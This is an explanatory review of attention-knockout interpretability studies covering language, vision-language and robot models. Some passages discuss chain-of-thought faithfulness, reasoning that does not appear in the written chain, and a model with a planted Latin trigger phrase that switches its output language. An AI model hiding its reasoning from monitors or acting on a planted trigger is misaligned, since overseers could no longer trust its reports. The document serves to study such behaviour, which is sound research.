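To find which register tokens mattered in a particular example, they blocked the last position from attending to those tokens in the final two layers. This shows which tokens the model relies on, but not what they contain. For evidence of the contents, they used a simple classifier, which recovered the expected partial paths from the register tokens' vectors with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 93 out of 100.

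Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the vectors at the register tokens with vectors from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away and almost none at five, but a significant effect on longer paths. Climbing from the goal alone should fail on those longer paths, so this experiment supports their explanation much more directly than the knockout does.

### Blocking a few edges in a few heads

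The experiments on factual recall block every head in several layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) instead blocks a small set of edges in two or three heads per model. It uses multiple-choice questions in which an item is linked to one culture. In one question, a festival needs a speaker on Feng Shui and can choose (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American or (c) either. Models usually choose (c).

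To measure how much the cultural link matters, they built 847 pairs of prompts covering 66 items. One prompt in each pair includes the identity associated with the item, and the other replaces it with an unrelated identity. For each prompt, they calculated

$$S = \ln \frac{P(c)}{P(a) + P(b)},$$

which is high when the model favours equal treatment. The binding strength is the size of the average difference in $S$ between the two kinds of prompt. For example, if $P(c)$ is 0.8 with the unrelated identity and 0.5 with the associated one, $S$ falls from 1.39 to 0, giving a binding strength of 1.39.

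Floro and Benedetto searched for heads whose attention from the identities to the item distinguished the two kinds of prompt. They then blocked the associated identity (the query position) from attending to the item (the key position) in those heads. Binding strength fell by 12–23% in four instruction-tuned models and by 9–17% in their base versions. Blocking the unrelated identity's edges or using randomly chosen heads produced no comparable fall.

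They had selected the heads using only the instruction-tuned models, so they infer that the mechanism forms during pretraining. However, the effect in base models is tiny in absolute terms. Base Mistral-7B had a binding strength of 0.044, compared with 3.45 after instruction tuning, and a 9% fall from 0.044 is only about 0.004.

They also varied the strength of the blocked signal. With $o$ for the head's normal output and $o_{\text{KO}}$ for its output under the knockout, they used

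$$o_{\text{scaled}} = o_{\text{KO}} + \alpha\,(o - o_{\text{KO}}).$$

A value of $\alpha = 0$ gives the knockout, $\alpha = 1$ gives the normal model, and larger values amplify the signal. On cultural questions, the knockout made the instruction-tuned models choose the associated identity 2–5 percentage points less often, while doubling the signal made them choose it 1–3 points more often. Amplification worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B, which at $\alpha = 3$ lost more accuracy on culturally neutral questions than it gained on cultural ones.

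Floro and Benedetto also asked the models directly which identity was most associated with each item. The associated identity shifted these answers three to six times as much as it shifted the decisions. From this comparison, which doesn't depend on the knockout, they conclude that the models have learned more about these associations than they use. The knockout also weakened the response to the direct questions, by at least as large a percentage as for the decisions in seven of the eight models. The heads therefore seem to help retrieve the association as well as apply it.

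### Chains of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A knockout can test which earlier steps a later step depends on. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on whole sentences in DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a 48-layer model. It used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

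In one experiment, researchers left the text unchanged but blocked all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence, in every layer and head. They measured how much the model's predictions for each later token changed using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Averaging its logarithm over the tokens in each later sentence gives a map of which sentences depend on which.

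The map mainly shows direct dependence. Suppose sentence 5 sets up an equation, sentence 6 solves it, and sentence 20 uses the solution. Blocking attention to sentence 5 may hardly change sentence 20, because the solution is still readable in sentence 6. But if the model had never written sentence 5, it might not have reached the solution.

To check the method, Bogdan and colleagues compared it with an experiment that needs no access to the model's internals. They had the model rewrite its chain of thought 100 times from a given sentence onwards, and measured how replacing that sentence changed what followed. The two maps were positively correlated for 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total. Some disagreement is expected because rewriting also captures indirect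 effects and involves random variation, but a correlation this low gives limited assurance about any single link in the knockout map. Their finding that planning and backtracking sentences have an outsized influence comes from the rewriting experiment and from attention patterns, not from the knockouts.

Knockouts can also test whether the final answer depends on the chain of thought or directly on the original input. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tests this on questions about where objects are in an image. Removing access to the image changed 38–50% of answers when three models answered directly, but at most 0.2% when they wrote a chain of thought first. Blocking the answer from attending to the conclusion of the chain changed 12–18%. By that stage, the models had put what they needed from the image into text, along with any mistakes in reading it.

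Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to turn such tests into a general measure of faithfulness, meaning how well a chain of thought reflects the way the model reached its answer. With $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer, they calculated

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big).$$

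One measure compares the model's normal answer with its answer when it can't attend to the prompt while answering. A large value suggests that the answer bypasses the chain of thought. A second measure blocks attention to the chain of thought instead, so a large value should mean that the answer depends on it.

Jia and colleagues tested the measures on science questions with a hint in the prompt, keeping the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. According to a panel of AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The second measure should therefore have been higher for Qwen3-8B, but it was lower. One possible reason is that the hint remains in the prompt. A model that openly follows the hint can still read it after losing access to its chain of thought, so its answer barely changes. The first measure was also flawed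 because it varied strongly with how certain the model was. The team came to prefer measures based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's vector.

Some of a model's useful computation may not appear in its chain of thought. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler tokens, which add no information, can improve Qwen3-235B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication. Blocking the last stretch of filler from attending to any earlier tokens did not remove the improvement. This result and the study's other experiments suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on one main route.

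Other models replace the written steps with vectors. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer model that produces six such latent vectors, between a start marker and an end marker, before it answers. Its task was to compute

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50},$$

with $s_2$ also taken modulo 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16.

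Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to both markers and all six latent vectors, which reduced accuracy to 3.8%. They then reopened one source at a time. Reopening any of the first four latent vectors restored most of the accuracy, but reopening either marker did not. Several positions therefore each hold enough of the intermediate result for the model to finish the calculation, and blocking them one by one would probably have made each look unimportant.

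## What have knockouts shown about vision-language models?

Vision-language models are language models that also accept images. Most combine a trained language model with a vision encoder, a network that cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. An adapter converts these vectors to the format of word embeddings, and the model places them in its input sequence as image tokens, usually before the text.

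Video produces many such tokens. The main model studied in *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) takes eight frames per video and 144 tokens per frame, so 1,152 tokens come before the question. Each token covers a small patch, and its neighbours often show parts of the same object, so blocking tokens one at a time would reveal little. Experimenters therefore block whole groups of edges, such as all those from the question to the image.

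If the image comes first and the model uses a causal mask, the question tokens can attend to the image, and the generated tokens can attend to both. The image tokens can't attend to the question, so their vectors are the same whatever the user asks.

### A summary in the question, details in the image

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, separated these routes in InternVL2-76B. They gave it 80 photographs with the prompt "describe the image" and compared its descriptions with and without a knockout. A language model listed the objects in each description and matched the two lists, which gave an F1 score between 0 and 1. Even descriptions that the knockout barely affected scored only about 0.8, because the language model does not identify objects consistently.

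When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image in every layer, the score was 0.4. Information about the image could then reach the description only through the prompt's text tokens, but the model still named prominent objects. For a photograph of a US Marine, it mentioned a person, sunglasses and greenery, but it left out the phone and the bottle and described a white cap as black.

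The model scored zero when the prompt's text tokens were blocked from attending to the image. The generated tokens could still attend to all of the image, but the model replied that it could not describe an image.

Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt's text tokens hold a global summary of the image, even though the words are generic. The first knockout supports this well, since the model had no other source for the objects it named. The second knockout is harder to interpret because the model refused the task instead of describing the image badly. It may need those tokens partly to detect that an image is present.

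To find out which layers matter, they blocked attention to the image from a given layer onwards. Blocking it from layer 40, about halfway through the model, had almost no effect, but the scores changed sharply for starting points between layers 20 and 40. They then allowed attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40. The score was 0.75–0.81 whether they applied this restriction to the prompt's text tokens, the generated tokens or both.

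Letting the generated tokens attend to the image in these layers therefore recovers most of what they lose without it. Attention maps suggest that the tokens read details from the part of the image they describe. For 231 objects that disappeared from the descriptions under the first knockout, the researchers checked where attention peaked without the knockout. In the middle layers, the peak was within one image token of the object in almost 73% of cases.

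In another experiment, the model processed an image with the generic prompt, and the researchers kept only part of the stored context before asking yes/no questions. Accuracy was 61% when they kept only the prompt's text tokens and 62% when they kept only the 2% of image tokens with the most attention. Keeping both raised it to 77%, so each source supplies information that the other lacks. Accuracy was 85% when the model reprocessed the full image for each question.

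### From frame to frame, then to the question

Answering questions about video can require an earlier stage, in which the model compares frames. Kim and colleagues started with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a 32-layer model trained on still images, and fine-tuned it on video. They tested it on five kinds of multiple-choice question from the TVBench benchmark, such as whether someone is putting on or taking off a jacket, and analysed the questions it answered correctly.

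Blocking the tokens of each frame from attending to earlier frames, in windows of nine layers, lowered the probability of the answer mainly in the early and middle layers. The same knockout had little effect on the original image model in most cases, so the dependence on these edges seems to come from the video training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from blocking the edges in half of the layers at once.

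| Question | Options | Layers 1–16 blocked | Layers 17–32 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two scenes | 2 | −18.0 | −0.8 |
| Which action came first | 2 | −20.2 | −0.7 |
| An action or its opposite | 2 | −24.1 | −0.5 |
| Direction of movement | 4 | −44.8 | −1.7 |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | −60.8 | −1.2 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the questions have different numbers of options. The model had answered all of them correctly, so a fall to random guessing would lower accuracy by 50 points with two options and 75 with four. The knockout caused just over a third of that drop for the order of scenes and about four fifths for counting.

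Kim and colleagues then blocked the question from attending to the video, and the last position from attending to the question. They divided the layers into groups of five and marked each group in which a knockout lowered the answer's probability by more than 5% on average. The next table shows the results for questions about an action or its opposite.

| Model | Between frames | Video to question | Question to last position |
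|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, video-tuned | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–25 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, video-tuned | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–30 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, video-tuned | 6–15 | 6–20 | 11–30 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 1–15 | 6–20 | 21–28 |

The transfer to the last position comes latest in all four models. The first two stages overlap heavily, but their order is clearer from the size of the effects. In the 13-billion-parameter model, blocking attention between frames lowered the probability by about 11% in both layers 6–10 and layers 11–15. Blocking attention from the question to the video lowered it by 17% in layers 6–10 and 29% in layers 11–15. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered it most, by 28%, in layers 21–25.

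Most of the information that the last position takes from the question comes from the tokens of the correct answer option. For questions about actions and scenes, these option tokens mainly get information directly from the video, but for questions about moving objects, information about the object first passes through the rest of the question, which names the object.

When Kim and colleagues removed the answer options and had the model complete a sentence, video and text information combined at the last position instead. In longer answers, the model relied increasingly on the verbs it had already written and less on direct access to the video.

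They also tested whether the routes they had found were enough on their own. They kept the edges in the layer ranges above and blocked most others, including every edge from the last position to the video. This left 42% of the edges in the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on TVBench fell only from 51.5% to 51.2%, while blocking the same number of edges at random reduced it to 40.1%. On TOMATO, another video benchmark, accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.2%, compared with 23.1% under random blocking. The TOMATO result is stronger evidence because the researchers had chosen the layer ranges using TVBench questions.

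The knockouts also helped trace errors. In some wrong answers, blocking the edges between frames made the wrong option less likely, which suggests the model had combined the frames incorrectly. In others, it made the wrong option more likely, which Kim and colleagues attribute to reliance on what a single frame shows. The later stages looked much the same as in correct answers.

### How long does the model need the image?

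While writing a long answer, a model could keep returning to the image or rely on what it has already stored. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this by varying both the layer and the generated token from which they cut the image edges. With a layer cutoff $\ell$ and a token cutoff $\tau$, their knockout blocks the answer's attention to the image at layer $k$ and generation step $t$ if

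$$k \ge \ell \quad \text{or} \quad t \ge \tau.$$

A layer cutoff applies from the first generated token, so to isolate the effect of timing, they blocked attention in all layers from step $\tau$ onwards. They kept the keys and values already in the cache. Most of their results come from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers.

One task was to count the objects of a given colour in a simple drawing. When the model answered immediately, it needed the image only while it processed the question. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image reduced accuracy if the block started before about layer 44, but blocking the positions after the question had no observed effect. On photographs from TallyQA, a counting dataset, the question tokens needed access to the image only up to about layer 24.

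When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it also needed the image during generation. On the drawings, cutting off access to the image after 32 tokens reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as cutting it off after one token, and by 64 tokens the loss was small. On TallyQA, cutting it off after 32 tokens caused no loss. The instruction to reason was not enough to create this dependence, since the knockout caused no loss when Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction but forced the model to answer immediately.

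The effect of cutting access to the image seems to depend on whether the text already contains the information the model needs, so token counts are only a rough guide. In a follow-up task, the model first had to find a quadrant, such as the one with the only red triangle, and then count the blue objects there. A correct first answer such as "lower right" doesn't give the colours of the other objects. If the first answer also listed the objects with their colours, cutting access to the image caused almost no loss. A list of the same length that gave only their shapes did not have this effect.

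Osaka and colleagues found a similar change in text that the model wrote itself. Cutting access just before the model wrote the first relevant colour lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but cutting it after the text contained the colours the model needed did not lower accuracy.

To test whether the early loss was just general disruption, they replaced the image's cached keys and values with those from a recoloured version that had a different correct count. The swap moved the model's answers toward the new count before the model had written the colours, but not afterwards. The early loss therefore reflects dependence on what the image shows. Writing the colours may not be what causes the change, since the model may also have settled on an answer by then.

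The visible text does not fully explain how much a model depends on the image later in an answer, because information stored while it processes the question also reduces that dependence. Osaka and colleagues replayed the first 64 tokens of an answer in two runs, one in which the question tokens could attend to the image and one in which they couldn't. They then cut access to the image for the rest of the answer. The loss was 6 points in the first run and 14 in the second. For openings that the model had originally written when the question tokens couldn't attend to the image, the losses were 16 and 36 points, respectively.

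Some of these results may be specific to the model. In the 48-layer InternVL3-14B, blocking the question from attending to the image increased later dependence at the start of the answer but not at later cutoffs. Osaka and colleagues did not establish the replay result for that model. They also warn that a loss of zero does not prove that the model doesn't use the image.

### The same block in two kinds of robot model

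*VLA-Trace* measures whether a simulated robot completes its task, using 200 attempts for each of the four groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives the average success rate when the knockout covers all layers.

| What is blocked | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Image and text from each other during prefill (π0.5), or access to the image during prefill (OpenVLA) | 40.0% | 0.0% |
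| Action tokens from the image during generation | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Action tokens from the text during generation | 83.1% | 0.0% |

π0.5 and OpenVLA store information in different places, which may explain why π0.5 appears to act mainly on the image and OpenVLA mainly on the text. OpenVLA uses causal attention and puts the image before the text, so the instruction can reach the action tokens only through the text tokens. Those tokens can also hold information about the image, so blocking the action tokens from them may remove both the instruction and image information.

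In π0.5, image and text attend to each other in both directions, so information from the instruction can enter the image tokens during prefill and reach the action tokens from there, even when the action tokens are blocked from the text. Results from LIBERO-Goal, which tests control by different goals, fit this explanation. Blocking the action tokens from the text left success at 96.5%, but blocking the exchange between image and text reduced it from 96.0% to 11.5%. The small effect of the first knockout therefore does not show that π0.5 fails to use its instructions. Changing the object named in the instruction is a better test of that, and it did not consistently redirect the robot.

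The results for text also combine the effects of the instruction and its formatting. On LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, blocking attention from π0.5's action tokens to the instruction lowered the score by 7.5 points, while blocking attention to only the start marker and the newline lowered it by 36. The all-layer knockout reported for OpenVLA does not separate the instruction from its template.

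One combination of knockouts suggests that some of the damage comes from misleading input. Blocking attention between image and text reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-10 from 93.5% to zero. Also blocking the action tokens from attending to the text raised success to 71.5%. If the first knockout had only removed necessary information, blocking more edges should not have helped. The text vectors computed without the image were probably causing the robot to take wrong actions.

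*VLA-Trace* also blocked single layers and windows of three, five and seven layers. On LIBERO-10, blocking π0.5's action tokens from attending to the image at the most vulnerable layer reduced success to 4%, while blocking them from the text had little effect at any layer. In OpenVLA, several separate layers were vulnerable, and success fell to zero when the knockout removed access to the text or the image during prefill. The visual information required for π0.5's movements seems to pass through a narrower range of layers than in OpenVLA.

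### Which stages recur?

In models that describe images or answer questions, text tokens take in visual information before the model answers, mostly in the early-to-middle or middle layers. Blocking attention to the image has much less effect in later layers. *Back to the Question* found that irrelevant images interfere through the same kind of transfer. Video adds a stage in which frames exchange information, and its importance depends on the question. Kim and colleagues found that blocking this exchange consistently hurt action recognition but had a much smaller average effect on spatial questions, many of which a single frame can answer.

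The exact depth also varies within a model. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the cutoffs are about 44 and 24. Studies differ most on whether producing the answer requires direct attention to the image. Detailed descriptions and step-by-step counting require it, at least for a time, but immediate counting and multiple-choice video questions do not. π0.5 depends on it almost completely when selecting a movement.

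Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching and found a similar dependence on the task. For pairs of images with the same question but different answers, they copied the text tokens' states from one run into the other, in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The model's answer followed the copied text states in 91% of cases for spatial relations in natural images, but followed the image in 97% of cases for naming an object. For questions about an object's position, the model used the direct route in simple drawings and mostly the text route in photographs.

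The route also depended on the wording of the prompt. Object naming used the direct route when the question was open, but Salazar and colleagues found that much of the information passed through the text when the prompt listed the possible answers. This may be one reason the video models, which had to choose from a list, could answer without any direct edge from the last position to the video.

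## Can information get around a blocked edge?

Suppose a model's answer depends on information from token A. At layer 3, token B attends to A and copies the information into its own residual stream. At layer 10, the last token attends to B and receives it. If an experimenter blocks the last token from attending to A in layers 8 to 12, the output stays the same even though the answer depends on A, so the knockout gives a false negative.

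The table lists the outcome of several knockouts in this model, where "every other token" means all tokens except A.

| Blocked attention | Layers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token to A | 8–12 | Unchanged |
| Last token to A | All | Unchanged |
| Every other token to A | 8–12 | Unchanged |
| B to A | 1–5 | Lost |
| Last token to B | 8–12 | Lost |
| Every other token to A | All | Lost |

Information can get around a block in three ways. It can cross the same edge at another layer, for example if the last token attends to A at layer 6. It can pass through an intermediate token, as it does here through B. Or it can already be in the query position's residual stream when the window begins, so the block comes too late.

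Widening the window of blocked layers stops information from crossing the edge at the added layers, but information can still pass through an intermediate token unless the experimenter also blocks that token from attending to A. If the query position already holds the information when the window begins, the window has to start earlier.

### Information already at the query position

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how long a model needs access to earlier tokens. They used 194 questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and three models with 32 layers each. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states of all tokens before the current one with random vectors of the same length, and let the model continue. Accuracy was close to chance when they did this too early, but normal in roughly the top 30% of layers.

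Another test replaced the states of "Italy" with those of "France" from a different prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made at layers up to a certain point, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third of the layers. By then the current position already held the information needed for the answer, so blocking its attention to "Italy" in those layers should change nothing, even though the answer depends on that word.

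Where this happens depends on the task and the model. On single-digit sums, the mathematical model Llemma-7B tolerated random states only in the top 10% of its layers. Skipping attention from any tested layer onwards reduced its accuracy to chance. On questions about a paragraph of text, Llama2-7B tolerated random states in its last few layers, but Mistral-7B and Yi-6B never fully regained their normal accuracy.

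Kulumba and colleagues found the same situation in the model with the planted Latin phrase. The phrase has nine tokens, and the ninth is also the last token of the prompt. From layer 28 of 32 onwards, corrupting any of the first eight tokens had little effect on the switch to French, but corrupting the ninth stopped it.

### How wide should the window be?

Geva and colleagues list leakage as a limitation of their method. If they block an edge at one layer, information may already have crossed between the two positions at an earlier layer. They blocked a range of layers to make this less likely. In their warning about leakage, they don't mention that information can also travel through intermediate tokens, a route that stays open even when more layers are blocked.

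Geva and colleagues repeated their main experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. In nearly every case, the last position depended on the relation in early layers and on the subject in later ones. The exception was GPT-2 with a window of one layer, where blocking the relation produced no significant change at any depth. A researcher who had only that result might have concluded that the last position doesn't need to attend to the relation. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers, so blocking attention to it in just one does little harm.

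The drops also grew as the windows widened. Wider windows may have closed other routes for the information, which would explain part of the growth, but Geva and colleagues attribute the growth to the model's reduced ability to put the input in context. A larger drop therefore does not necessarily show more accurately how much the model depends on one piece of information. Blocking unrelated edges in the same window gives some idea of how much damage the width alone causes.

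Wide windows also make it harder to tell where the transfer happens. The next table shows which window centres would produce an effect in two cases. In the first, the last token receives the information only at layer 10. In the second, it receives the information at both layers 6 and 10, and either transfer alone is enough.

| Window width | One transfer, at layer 10 | Transfers at 6 and 10, either enough |
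|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 3 | 9–11 | None |
| 5 | 8–12 | 8 |
| 9 | 6–14 | 6–10 |
| 13 | 4–16 | 4–12 |

When information transfers at one layer, blocking a window of 13 layers produces an effect at 13 different window centres. When it transfers at two layers, narrow windows don't reveal the dependence at all. A window of five layers reveals it only when centred at layer 8, because only then does it cover both transfer layers, but no transfer happens at layer 8 itself. A peak in a knockout plot therefore marks the middle of a damaging window, which is not always a layer that carries the information.

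*From Senses to Decisions* compared windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on a task where a model had to identify who was speaking in a video. Windows of one and three layers gave shallow, noisy drops, which the study attributes to information bypassing the block. A window of 11 blurred the result enough to hide the layer where the model stopped depending on the last position's access to the question. Windows of seven and nine gave clear drops, but the study chose seven because nine also tended to hide that layer.

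The right window width also depends on the depth of the model. A window of nine layers covers 25% of the study's 36-layer model and 32% of its 28-layer ones. Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers out of 48 and five out of 28, each a little under a fifth of the network.

The number of layers blocked sometimes makes little difference. *Instruction Anchor* normally uses a window of three layers, but it also repeated its analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with other widths. The size of the effects changed slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one window size. It doesn't rule out a detour through other tokens, because that route would remain open at every width.

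### A detour through the question

*Back to the Question* shows how much such a detour can hide. The study took 9,052 multiple-choice questions about single images from five benchmarks and added up to five irrelevant images (distractors) to each question. For most of the benchmarks, the researchers screened out distractors that could have supported an answer on their own. They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the answer order.

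With five distractors, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 70.7% to 51.4%. Averaged over the rotations instead, accuracy fell by 13.1 points. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points, so difficulty finding the right image was not the main cause. Input length was not the main cause either, since black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

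The attention weights hinted at the route. The readout position placed more than 90% of its attention on text, and adding five distractors barely changed this. The question tokens placed 10–15% of their attention on images. The relevant image received 57–66% of that image attention with one distractor, but 23–39% with five.

The researchers used knockouts to test this route on 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with the relevant image alone but not with five distractors added. To check whether blocking also caused errors, they used another 4,118 questions that the model answered correctly in both conditions. The table gives the percentage of failures repaired by blocking different parts of the model, which has 28 layers numbered from zero. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong when they blocked layers 9–17.

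| Blocked attention | 0–8 | 9–17 | 18–27 | All | Spoiled (9–17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout position to distractors | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| All text after the images to distractors | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% | 5% |
| Everything else to distractors | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% | 5% |
| Every image to anything before it | 29% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 57% |

Blocking only the readout position's attention to the distractors in layers 9–17 gave a repair rate of 3%. Extending the block to all 28 layers made no difference, so information crossing the same edge at other layers can't explain the weak result. Blocking the other text tokens' attention to the distractors as well raised the repair rate in layers 9–17 to 47%. Most of the interference therefore reaches the answer through tokens such as those of the question, which take in information from the distractors and pass it on. Blocking the readout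 position alone might have suggested that distractors hardly affect the answer.

Full deletion in the same layers repaired 56% of failures, including 92% of those that the text knockout had repaired, so the two interventions mostly fix the same failures. The gap between them is wider over all layers, where the text knockout repaired 57% and full deletion repaired 76%. One possible reason is that the text knockout leaves another indirect route open. The relevant image can still attend to distractors that come before it, and the text can then attend to the relevant image.

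Results from the early layers fit this explanation. In layers 0–8, preventing each image from attending to anything before it repaired 29% of failures, compared with 10% in layers 9–17. But this mask also stops the relevant image from attending to the system prompt and the first token, so the 57% damage rate in the middle layers doesn't show that the model needs the images to exchange information.

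Even fully deleting attention to the distractors in every layer left 24% of failures unrepaired. No token outside the distractors could attend to them in that run, so their content could not have reached the answer. The distractors still lengthened the input and shifted the position numbers of later tokens, which may account for some of these failures.

The four knockouts don't show how much the direct route can carry on its own. Blocking only that route had little effect, but the text route was still open. A further test could block all the text except the readout position. If this also repaired about 47% of the errors, the direct route would add little. If it repaired far fewer, either route would be enough to cause many of the errors.

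The study also trained the model to give similar answers with and without distractors. Accuracy with five distractors rose to 67.0%, and the question tokens shifted their attention toward the relevant image, mainly in layers 9–17. This shift fits the knockout results, although ordinary training on the same examples produced a similar shift and reached 64.1% accuracy.

### Using growing windows to date a transfer

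Leakage can serve as evidence in a cumulative knockout, which blocks an edge from some layer onwards. If the block has no effect, any information the model needs from that edge has probably already crossed. The layer cutoffs in the studies of image descriptions and counting rely on this reasoning. A forward window instead blocks the edge from the first layer up to a later one, to test whether the model can still get the information afterwards.

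Using both gives more information than using either alone. The next table shows where the answer would disappear if the last token received information from B only at layer 10, or at layers 6 and 10.

| Transfers from B to the last token | Forward window: lost once it reaches | Backward window: lost once it reaches back to |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 only | 10 | 10 |
| Layers 6 and 10, either enough | 10 | 6 |
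| Layers 6 and 10, both needed | 6 | 10 |

If the forward and backward windows first impair the output at the same layer, the transfer probably happens there. If the forward window has to reach a later layer than the backward one, the information can be transferred at more than one layer. If the forward window impairs the output at an earlier layer than the backward one, the model needs access to the information at more than one stage.

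Kulumba and colleagues found the last of these patterns. The forward window stopped the switch to French as soon as it covered the first layer (layer 0), while the backward window gradually weakened the switch as the window grew back to layer 17. Layers 0 and 17 also stood out as critical when they tested layers one at a time.

However, the effect at layer 0 doesn't show that the last position receives the signal there. Zeroing the stored keys and values of the Latin phrase also prevents its tokens from combining with one another. This matters because the switch depends on the order of the tokens within each Latin word. When the words were rearranged but kept intact, the switch still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five new orders, but shuffling all nine tokens largely stopped it from working.

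Activation patching gave a narrower range of layers for the transfer. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the phrase, then restored the last position's normal state at one layer at a time. The switch to French returned mainly as they moved the restoration from layer 3 to layer 7, so most of the signal seems to reach the last position in those layers. They don't know what layer 17 contributes, and removing its attention output reduced the effect too little to settle the question. The backward test therefore doesn't show that the transfer happens at layer 17.

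Cumulative windows show which layers carry information across the blocked edge, but not across other edges. In the example with A and B, blocking the last token from attending to A would have no effect, however large either window grew. To find the layers used by each step, the experimenter would have to block B from attending to A and, in a separate test, block the last token from attending to B.

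### Learning about a token without attending to it

So far, the information has always travelled along some edge with a substantial attention weight. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) found that a head can also encode something about a token that it barely attends to. They trained a small two-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers. To find out what an internal vector encodes, they trained a second model to generate other inputs that produce nearly the same vector. Whatever those inputs have in common is probably what the vector represents.

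In one sum, a first-layer head at the equals sign attended almost entirely to the tens digit of the second number, which was 8. As expected, the generated inputs all had 8 as one tens digit. But the other tens digit was always at least 4, so the two digits produced a carry. The head's output therefore contained information about a digit it barely attended to.

Huang and colleagues then wrote inputs in which the other digit was too small. The head's output and attention pattern were both very different. Because a digit that was too small would have attracted attention, the lack of attention to the original digit indicated that it was not too small. The keys and queries had passed on this information even though the digit's value vector contributed almost nothing.

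Some invented scores show why a knockout would miss this. Suppose the 8 always has a score of 3, and the other digit has a score of 6 if it is below 4 and −3 otherwise. The head then gives the 8 these weights:

| Other digit | Normal weight on the 8 | Weight after blocking the other digit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0.998 | 1 |

When the other digit is 4 or more, blocking attention to it raises the weight on the 8 only from 0.998 to 1. The output hardly changes, so a researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the head's output doesn't depend on that digit. When the digit is below 4, the same knockout makes the output almost identical to what the head normally produces for a digit of 4 or more. Later layers would then receive false information about the carry.

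This route differs from leakage through another token because the information enters through the head the experimenter is blocking. Changing the digit in the input and comparing the head's outputs would reveal this route.

### Which conclusions survive?

Geva and colleagues argue that the edges they found are critical even if some information leaks around them. They are right about leakage, which can shrink the effect of blocking an edge but can't create one. If blocking an edge removes the answer, the other routes were not enough to replace it. The effect could still come from general disruption, so the evidence is stronger when blocking other edges doesn't have the same effect.

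Khan and colleagues' experiments meet this standard well. Blocking the markers' attention to their own option names removed most of the model's tendency to follow a misplaced name, but when the names were in their original places, accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers' attention to the other options or the text in the same layers had no effect on this tendency, and neither did the control with the question. On two kinds of question that the researchers had not used to select the layers, blocking attention to the names also cut the rate at which the model followed the misplaced name from 75.0% to 19.4%.

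The model has no causal mask, so information about the names could have reached the markers through the description tokens. But blocking attention to the descriptions made the model follow the names more often, which suggests that this route was not important for the shortcut. Some of the cases in which the model still followed the name may be due to leakage, and others may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the name.

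A null result shows only that the model can produce the answer on these inputs without these edges in these layers. The key position may still be relevant, and the edge may normally carry information. The result also doesn't show that leakage occurred, since another key position in the same head may hold the same information, or later components may compensate for the loss.

A researcher can make a null result more informative by widening the knockout in stages, first to all layers and then to all other query positions. If the model still gives the answer when no position can attend to the key position at any layer, it didn't need the content of that token. If the answer disappears only in the widest test, the intermediate stages can help locate the route the information took around the blocked edge.

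Leakage also makes it risky to compare effect sizes. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking the subject did more damage than blocking the relation, but this may be because information about the relation has more ways around the block, not because the subject matters more.

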